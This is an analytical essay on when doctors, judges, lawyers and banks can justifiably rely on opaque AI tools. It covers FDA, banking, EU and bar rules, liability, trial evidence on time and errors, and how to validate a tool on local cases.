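Details of a prompt can alter a tool's output, so the way a user presents a task may affect how well the tool does it. In an invented example, a law firm tests a tool with prompts that describe the client as the tenant in a dispute, and the tool finds 16 of the 20 relevant cases. When a prompt describes the client as the landlord in the same dispute, the tool finds only 12 and gives no sign that it has missed more. The firm's test would then overstate how well the tool works for landlords. Testers would have to vary both the task and the way prompts present it to detect such a gap.

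A hospital can avoid much of this by turning the general-purpose tool into a narrow one. It could use a chatbot only to draft discharge letters, with a fixed prompt and model version, test it on the hospital's own records, and repeat the test after every change. Physicians could then rely on it for that task without knowing how it works, much as London and Durán and Jongsma describe. A physician who asks the same chatbot an unusual question has no such test results to support the answer, so her justification for acting on it has to come mainly from what she can check.

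### When the reasons are part of the decision

Relying on a tool that nobody can explain is harder to justify for a judge than for a physician. If a treatment works, the patient gets what she came for, even if nobody can explain why it worked. But a judge owes the losing party reasons as well as a correct result. Those reasons show that the judge considered the party's arguments, give an appeal court something to review, and in many legal systems guide later cases.

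Suppose a tool predicts the outcome of contract disputes and agrees with experienced judges 95% of the time. A judge dismisses a claim and writes only that the tool recommended dismissal. The tool's record may justify her belief that most judges would have dismissed the claim. But however accurate the tool is, the claimant can't learn from the judgment what was wrong with the claim, or appeal on the ground that the reasoning was mistaken, because the judgment contains no reasoning.

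Validation is also harder in court. A dosing tool's predictions can be checked against drug levels in the blood, but in a disputed case the only answers to check against may be other judges' decisions. If those judges were biased against some litigants, a tool that reproduced the bias would score well.

The judge could also ask the tool to draft the reasons. They can justify the decision if she works through the arguments, checks the law and the evidence, and accepts each step as her own, just as they can when a clerk writes the first draft. But she might start from the tool's conclusion and find its argument convincing because it is well written. She could reduce this risk by reaching a provisional view before she sees the draft.

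Juries in many countries return verdicts without giving reasons, and people generally accept this. But a jury's authority comes from a public procedure in which citizens hear both sides and deliberate under rules that the parties can challenge. An opaque tool has no such procedure behind it, however accurate it is. A judge can still use a chatbot to search a transcript or find precedents, since she can check what it finds. She owes the parties her own judgment, though, so she cannot hand over the reasoning.

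## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

The rules on opaque tools differ by profession, and a tool can meet one requirement but fail the others. One test in American medical device law is whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. Bank supervisors have traditionally asked whether a bank understands its models. European law gives people affected by some decisions a right to reasons. Bar associations and courts require lawyers to check what they submit.

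### A basis the clinician can review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The maker must intend the software to meet all four criteria:

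- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

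Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and makers of most devices that carry real risk have to give the FDA evidence before selling them. A maker can therefore either let clinicians check the recommendations or convince the FDA that the software works.

The FDA suggests that makers help clinicians review a recommendation by stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. These suggestions do not require makers to reveal the computation. Makers can summarize the general approach as "AI/ML techniques", provided they also give the clinician the other information.

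The guidance includes hypothetical products that pass or fail. One lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It passes because it names the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and reports missing data. Another suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It fails because the clinician cannot tell which facts it took from the record, which variables influenced the result most, or whether the training cases resemble her patients. A third ranks treatments for depression. Its inputs are clear, but it fails because the clinician cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient.

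### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

A physician who asks a chatbot for a dose usually wants one answer. The FDA does not consider software that issues a specific directive to be "supporting" a decision, so such software falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The 2022 version of the guidance did not include this allowance.

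This protection is weaker than the exemption, because the software is still legally a device and the agency could change its policy. It is also unclear whether the allowance would cover a tool that recommends a cefepime dose for a patient whose kidneys have failed. If specialists would accept several doses, a tool that gives only one does not meet the condition that only one option is appropriate.

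The FDA does not extend this allowance to urgent decisions, because it does not accept that a clinician who has to act at once can review the basis of a recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is a tool that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours. A tool that estimates a patient's longer-term risk can still qualify for the allowance.

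The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experimental support for this is weak, since time pressure made little difference in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study. But the rule doesn't depend on that claim, because a physician with thirty seconds to decide can't read a guideline, however sceptical she is.

### Would a chatbot's stated reasons be enough?

A chatbot's written reasons probably do not, by themselves, meet the FDA's expectation that software show the basis for its recommendations. "Basis" could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation or the factors that led the software to it, and the FDA seems to want both. It asks for identifiable sources, but it also faults a mammogram product for not disclosing the variables that influenced its output. A chatbot's reasons for recommending a dose may be medically sound, but nobody can confirm from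 the text that they determined the dose.

The request for validation results is just as hard to meet. A developer can publish scores on medical exams, but a physician needs to know how the tool performs on patients like hers, and physicians can ask a general-purpose tool about any patient.

A narrower product built on the same model has a much better chance. Suppose a company limits it to antibiotic dosing in adults and has it search named guidelines. The product shows the relevant passage beside each dose and lists the patient details it used, and the company publishes test results for patients with kidney failure. A physician could then review the basis for a dose in the way that matters most to her, even though the model is just as opaque.

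Many of the chatbots that physicians use are never subject to this test. Whether software is a device depends on its maker's intended use, and a company that sells a chatbot for general use can say it isn't intended for treating patients. The FDA regulates products and leaves the regulation of medical practice mainly to the states. A physician who asks a free chatbot for a dose may therefore be relying on a tool that no one was required to make reviewable or prove accurate.

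The exemption also assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on her own judgment. Chanda and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt this, because physicians usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that their design meets the criterion. The most informative test would include deliberately wrong recommendations.

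### A model the bank understands

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that applied to American banks for 15 years. Banks were expected to document how a model worked, have independent staff validate it and let the people who used it question its assumptions when the results made no sense. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that for models bought from a vendor, banks could rely more on benchmarks and on testing how the output changed with the inputs. In a 2021 handbook, the OCC went further and expected banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

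On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

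The exclusion left banks without guidance on the least explainable models they use. According to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a footnote tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for excluded tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies were right to remove rules that did not fit language models but created a risk by not replacing them. It predicts that examiners will ask about these tools anyway.

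In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

On 4 November, the OCC published the most detailed response, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general, following an executive order, and does not imply that the systems surpass people. The framework grades a use more by the harm it could do and how much people supervise it than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced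 model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as only one of several factors in a risk assessment. Others include whether the bank can reverse the decision and how much it affects customers. The framework warns that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain and legal breaches harder to detect, but it creates no new requirements for banks.

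No federal guidance on model risk requires a national bank to understand its chatbot, but other laws can still rule out an opaque tool for a particular decision. Morrison Foerster notes that, according to the framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal duties. One of these duties is to give rejected loan applicants specific reasons. A bank that lets a chatbot decide loan applications and can't establish specific reasons for a rejection breaks the law, even if its examiners are satisfied with its controls.

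The central bank of the United Arab Emirates set a much stricter rule in its model standards of November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under these standards, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Applied literally, this would exclude all the leading language models, since even their developers do not fully understand them. Japan's regulator instead accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model with the best information it can get.

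An advantage of the Emirati rule is that banks can't use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for not understanding a model. But few complex models of any kind could be "fully" understood, and a bank under pressure to use them might certify an understanding it doesn't have. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, about half said they only partly understood the AI they used.

### Trading some explainability for performance

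Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules demand the most explanation from the models that are hardest to explain, because supervisors apply model rules most strictly to the riskiest models and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier. If supervisors enforced this demand strictly, banks would have to give up models that detect fraud or predict defaults better than simple ones do, and customers would bear some of the cost.

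Their proposal begins with a burden of proof. A bank that wants a complex model should show how much better it performs than a simpler rival, in a range of scenarios. If the advantage is clear and large, the supervisor could waive part of the explainability standard in return for safeguards:

- The bank, and possibly outsiders, would frequently test whether the outputs stay stable.
- Staff would monitor the results and oversee the model more closely than usual.
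- An automatic circuit breaker would stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions.
- Where a failure could endanger the bank or its customers, the bank would be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank profits from a low figure. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of loan, or setting a floor. If the standard method required £100 million and the floor were 80% of that, a bank whose model calculated £60 million would still have to hold £80 million. The floor limits the damage from an error even if nobody can find it, which no explanation of the model could guarantee.

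The argument works well for a model that predicts defaults, because a bank can compare the predictions with what borrowers later do. It is harder to apply to a chatbot. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would restrict waivers to models with a limited explainability gap, and they expect that firms may have to use language models only for low-risk activities. A bank would also struggle to prove that a chatbot performs better on tasks with no single right answer, such as drafting a credit memo. The stability test needs adapting too, because a chatbot's wording changes from one run to the next. The bank would have to decide which differences matter, for example a changed recommendation but not a changed sentence.

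### Reasons for the person affected

A borrower who is refused a loan has different needs than a supervisor does. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote it. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires, but the person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

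The EU's Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

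That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Maya that she would have got her loan with an income of £37,500. The words "actually applied" seem to mean that an explanation must be faithful and not just plausible, which matters even more for language models. A lender that asked a chatbot to justify a refusal afterwards and sent its answer to the applicant would have no evidence that the answer met this standard.

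The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information protected has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This only helps if the company has the information, because no court can order a lender to produce an explanation that the chatbot's own developer doesn't have.

Having an employee approve every recommendation may not be enough for a lender to avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A banker who weighs a chatbot's analysis with other evidence is probably outside the rule, but one who nearly always accepts its recommendation may not be.

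### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges research and apply the law. Other high-risk systems are parts of regulated products, such as some medical devices. The Act does not list ordinary AI research tools for lawyers as high-risk.

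In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. Credit assessment is among the uses affected, according to National Law Review. The table gives the current dates for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

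| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A design that lets deployers interpret the output, with instructions that state its accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, assigning competent overseers, keeping logs and informing the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
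| 86 | Deployer | Explaining a decision to a person it harms, on request | 2 August 2026 |

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the first three articles apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so most patients will not be able to use it to question advice from a medical device.

None of these articles requires a provider to disclose the model's inner workings. Article 13 requires that a bank be able to interpret the output and use it properly. Test results and clear warnings could do much to make that possible. Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. It requires that systems be designed so that overseers can stay aware of this bias, although awareness did not protect the AI-trained physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT.

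*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. How hard these are to give depends on whether the professional or the system made the decision. Suppose a banker uses a chatbot to summarise an application, then refuses the loan because repayments would take up half the applicant's income. She can explain both the chatbot's role and her own reason without knowing anything about the model. If she instead adopted the chatbot's recommendation to refuse, the main elements of the decision are in the model, and she cannot reliably report them.

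The amended timetable in *Article 113* of the EU AI Act postpones the sections that contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the Act's general date appears to apply to it. A lender may therefore already owe explanations, 16 months before its provider has to supply the information that would help it give them. The lender could argue that the Article 86 right to an explanation has no effect yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems is also postponed. The timetable alone does not settle which reading is correct.

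Even where the duty is clear, the evidence may be missing. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings that shaped a result. A bank could fix most of this now by recording these for every decision. It could then rerun a case and test which facts changed the outcome, although the record would not explain the model's reasoning.

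Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A bank that starts scoring borrowers with an ordinary chatbot could therefore have to write the instructions and accuracy figures for a model it did not build. Systems already on the market get a grace period, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it lasts only while their design stays unchanged. Developers often replace chatbot models, so few systems built on them are likely to benefit for long.

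Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers already have to support their staff's knowledge of AI. This duty covers all AI systems, including chatbots used by lawyers.

### Checks by the professional

Professional bodies put the duty on the person who uses the tool. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies its existing model rules to generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and cannot do, but does not have to be an expert in the technology. She must protect clients' confidential information and tell a client in advance if the tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle based on a predicted outcome.

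How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If she has already compared its summaries with a smaller sample of the contracts and found them accurate, she may be able to rely on that track record instead of reading the whole set. The opinion does not state how large the sample should be. If she finds no errors in 30 summaries, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, so a contract that could decide the case still deserves a full reading.

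The opinion sets a stricter rule for court filings, requiring lawyers to review the tool's output, including the citations, and correct any mistakes. England's High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde* (2025), a ruling on two cases involving false citations. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Neither the bar association nor the court suggested that an explanation from the tool could replace this check.

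Regulators can also bar an AI tool from a task that is too hard to check. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help small businesses recover debts. The system is not allowed to propose case law, because it might invent cases, and named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

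Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, accepts the use of AI for summaries and administrative work but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Judges remain personally responsible for what they publish. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify AI output. Both fit the view that a judge who gives reasons must be able to defend each one.

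The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, took a similar position in 2024. It advised that a physician who uses AI is responsible for the decision and must be able to give a rationale for it, whatever reasoning the tool supplied. For example, she can defend a dose by citing the drug's label, which she could have consulted without the chatbot, but she cannot defend it by citing the chatbot's explanation.

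### Who is liable when an approved tool is wrong?

Approval of a tool, by a regulator or an employer, does not generally excuse the professional who uses it. In the United States, an injured patient who sues a physician for negligence has to show that the care fell below the accepted standard and caused harm. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 what this would mean for physicians who use AI. In each of these cases, the patient comes to harm:

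| The tool recommends | The advice is | The physician | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

A physician is legally safest if she gives standard care, whether or not the tool is right. The law therefore discourages her from following good but unusual advice, which is where a tool that draws on more knowledge than she has could help most. This could change if consulting AI became part of standard care, since she might then have to justify ignoring it.

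Patients can also sue the maker, but FDA approval sometimes prevents this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the strictest form of FDA approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. Most AI devices have taken a lighter route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and this route generally does not block such claims. An ordinary chatbot has no FDA approval, so its maker cannot use this defense, but a patient would face other obstacles, such as the maker's argument that it never intended the product for medical use.

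A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so claimants do not have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, and the claim is likely to be sound, a court can presume what the claimant can't prove. The maker of an opaque tool therefore bears some of the legal risk that its opacity creates. The directive covers injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because of a false citation, or a business that loses money on a faulty analysis, would have to seek compensation from the professional or under a contract.

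Organisations that deploy the tools may have little protection either. American Banker warns that courts are placing liability on the deploying organisation, while vendors cap their own liability at 12 months of fees. If a bank paid £200,000 a year for a tool and owed customers £5 million for its errors, it would recover at most £200,000 from the vendor. Since January 2026, insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

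The main unsettled question is how courts will divide the blame between a professional, her employer and a developer when each did what the rules required. An injured person will usually find it easier to sue the professional than the developer. A court doesn't need an explanation of the model to judge whether a physician should have looked up a dose, but a claim against the developer may require proof of a defect that no expert can locate.

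## When do savings in time justify using the tool?

A tool can comply with every rule and still not be worth using. The time it saves is what remains after the professional has checked its answer, and she has to weigh that time against the harm from errors she misses. In several medical trials, staff with a tool took at least as long as those without one but did better work.

### What trials found on time, quality and outcomes

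The best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious mistake. The officers still do all their usual work and the tool adds a check, so it was unlikely to save much time.

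*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool in early 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial of an almost identical tool at the same network, with 103 officers and 9,691 patients. Both studies randomly assigned which officers got the tool.

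| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of a better rating 74% higher |
| Treatment | 13% fewer errors with the tool | Odds of a better rating 71% higher |
| Patients | Not feeling better about a week later: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Median time per visit | 16.4 minutes with the tool, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

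In the earlier study, officers with the tool spent 3.4 more minutes on a typical visit and made one fewer treatment error in every 13.9 visits. Each error avoided therefore took about 48 minutes of their time. That extra time is worthwhile if the error would have harmed someone, but neither study showed that patients did better.

Errors can fall while outcomes stay the same, because most treatment errors don't make the treatment fail. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one error in 20 led to a failure, the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so they would probably have missed a fall of only 3.6. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, also says that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves (University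 of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*).

Officers also left much of the tool's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly.

The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. In both studies, physicians judged the officers' decisions from written records, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. In the earlier study, which OpenAI funded, two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

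The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the other. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have made no difference.

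American physicians also worked more slowly with a chatbot when deciding how to manage a patient's care. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for the others, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Graders did not deduct points for wrong answers, which favours longer responses. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 6.5 points to 3.7. The two groups' answers received similar ratings for potential harm.

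GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% on those cases, about the same as the physicians who used it. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, had a median score of 89% on the same five cases, compared with 34% for physicians with their usual resources. The researchers also tested the related model o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced physicians.

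Those experiments tested the model without a physician and used only text. In the emergency department, they covered diagnosis but not treatment. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in actual patient care. The Kenyan results are a reason to wait for such trials before assuming that better answers will make patients healthier.

The time savings are clearer in legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 66 law students reviewed requests for judgment against people who had not responded to a lawsuit over a debt. Half the students had a tool that recommended whether each of seven legal requirements was met and quoted the relevant passages from the case file. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the other students and 25.9% faster, saving about 90 seconds per case. The tool saved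 the most time where students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. Students followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations, but its correct ones helped them more often.

Results for writing and analysis depend on what the researchers measured. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found in a trial with law students that GPT-4 made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview and the legal research tool Vincent AI. Both improved the quality of students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. But Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent AI mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, while accuracy barely changed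 and fell in one task.

Timing a student's work also leaves out the checking a lawyer must do before relying on it. In Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a senior associate recalls asking a junior colleague to double-check a Microsoft Copilot analysis because it was vital to the case. The check took more time than the AI had saved.

### A rule for weighing time against errors

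An organisation can compare the time saved with the cost of added errors by putting both in hours of professional time:

net benefit = N × s − N × (e₁ − e₀) × C

N is the number of cases, and s is the time saved per case after subtracting the time spent checking. e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with the tool, counting only errors that remain after the check. C is the average cost of such an error.

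Suppose the tool saves a firm 15 minutes on each of 1,000 cases but raises the error rate from 4% to 6%. The firm saves 250 hours and makes 20 extra errors, which is 12.5 hours saved per extra error. If an hour of a lawyer's time is worth £100, using the tool is justified only if the extra errors cost less than £1,250 each on average. A misspelt name costs far less than that, but a missed deadline can cost far more.

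If the tool both saves time and reduces errors, as in the study of default judgments, it is worth using no matter how serious an error would be. If it takes extra time but reduces errors, as in the earlier Kenyan study, it is worth using only when avoiding an error is worth more than the extra time needed to avoid it.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the professional catches. Suppose the tool makes 100 errors in the 1,000 cases, and a quick check catches 40 of them. That leaves the 60 errors in the example above, compared with 40 when the firm works without the tool. A longer check uses up some of the time saved but catches more:

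| Check | Errors caught | Errors left | Hours saved | Net benefit if an error costs 2 hours | If it costs 10 hours | If it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 | 60 | 250 | 210 | 50 | −1,750 |
| 5 minutes longer | 60 | 40 | 167 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 12 minutes longer | 80 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 250 | 2,050 |

When errors lose the firm little time, the quick check is best. When an error loses it 10 hours or more, the longest check is best, although it takes up four fifths of the time the tool saves. Yuvaraj's argument that checking cancels the benefit of AI is therefore only partly right here, because the lawyers save little time but finish with half as many errors as they would without the tool.

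These detection rates are invented, and a longer check will not always catch more errors. Rereading cannot settle a prognosis, for example. But where the tool can cite the passage that supports its answer, a lawyer may catch more errors in the same time. If she caught 60 errors with the quick check, the firm would still save all 250 hours and make no extra errors.

The firm should also allow for uncertainty in its figures. If it measured the error rates of 4% and 6% on 200 cases each, it saw only 8 and 12 errors. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points in the tool's favour to 6 points against it. If it is 6 points against, using the tool saves time overall only if each error loses the firm less than about 4 hours.

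### What the sum leaves out

The organisation saves time, but the patient or client usually suffers from the errors. If a hospital saves 250 hours and 20 patients receive the wrong treatment, the total benefit may exceed the total harm even though none of those patients gains anything. One test is whether the hospital would still use the tool if it had to compensate each of them in full. How the hospital used the hours would also matter. A thousand extra fifteen-minute appointments would benefit other patients, but ending each shift slightly earlier would not.

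Some errors cannot be put right. A lawyer may be unable to revive a claim after the deadline, and nobody can compensate a patient who has died. The average time lost per error doesn't show how serious the worst errors are. Twenty errors with an average loss of 10 hours could be 20 nuisances, or 19 trivial slips and one disaster. An organisation should therefore count serious errors separately and set a limit on them that no saving in time can override.

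In the sum, 20 errors also count the same whether they occur separately or together. If a hospital's physicians all use one model that is wrong about a drug interaction, every patient they treat who takes both drugs may be at risk. Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If a drafter and a reviewer each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors because they rely on the same chatbot, up to 10% could. But once someone notices a shared error, the organisation can search for every affected case and fix the cause.

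A later loss of skill could offset the time saved, but the evidence on such a loss is mixed. Sánchez notes that doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI became routine, but some people seem to learn from a tool. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the signals and stayed about the same among those who did not. This suggests that officers who saw the signals had begun to avoid the mistakes before any warning.

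Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a similar result in about 100 law students. Those who used AI to synthesise legal materials also did better on the next task, which everyone did without AI. They may have learned more, or they may have started it with better notes. When all the students later used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. None of this shows what happens to a lawyer who relies on AI for ten years. An organisation could find out by having staff do some cases unaided each month and tracking the results.

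Rejecting a tool can also cause harm. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that a Los Angeles court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Debtors respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so usually nobody objects. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and receive up to 30,000 requests a year. If 4% of those requests have such defects, more than a thousand people a year could face a judgment that the court should have refused.

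Rejecting the tool because it sometimes misleads its users would not help the people whose cases the court handles. The court should compare work done with the tool with its present work, not with a perfect review. The student trial does not settle how much the court would gain, because the court's attorneys are more experienced than the students and have less than half as long per case. Brodeur and colleagues argue similarly that wider use of these tools in medicine might reduce the costs of diagnostic error, delay and lack of access.

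### Testing the tool on local cases

A hospital can't take its values for s, e₀ and e₁ from published trials, because its patients, staff and prompts differ from those in the trials. Regulatory approval doesn't provide these values either. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study that found only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

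The hospital should first run the tool on past cases from the place where staff will use it. Experts should grade the tool's answers and the staff's answers without knowing which is which. The sample should include enough difficult cases, such as patients with kidney failure, because a good average can hide poor results for them. The hospital should also time staff as they check the tool's answers, since this is the figure vendors are least likely to have.

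If the experts find no serious errors, the hospital can estimate how common they might still be. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 cases without a serious error, the hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

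An upper limit of 1% on the rate of serious errors may still be too high. A hospital with 10,000 such cases a year could have up to 100 serious errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would have to check 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. A single serious error among the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles future cases and that the graders notice every serious error. If they notice only 80% of serious errors, the limit is 1.25% even when they find none in the 300 cases.

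New cases may differ from past ones in unexpected ways, so the next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a narrow model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model scored 0.90 on the original data, meaning it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not 90% of the time. On new patients the score fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

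The team first suspected that the new patients were younger or had problems in a different kidney, but adjusting for this made little difference. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. No infant was harmed, because the clinicians had never seen the predictions. A chatbot could fail for similarly mundane reasons, such as a ward's private abbreviations or a scanned page it cannot read.

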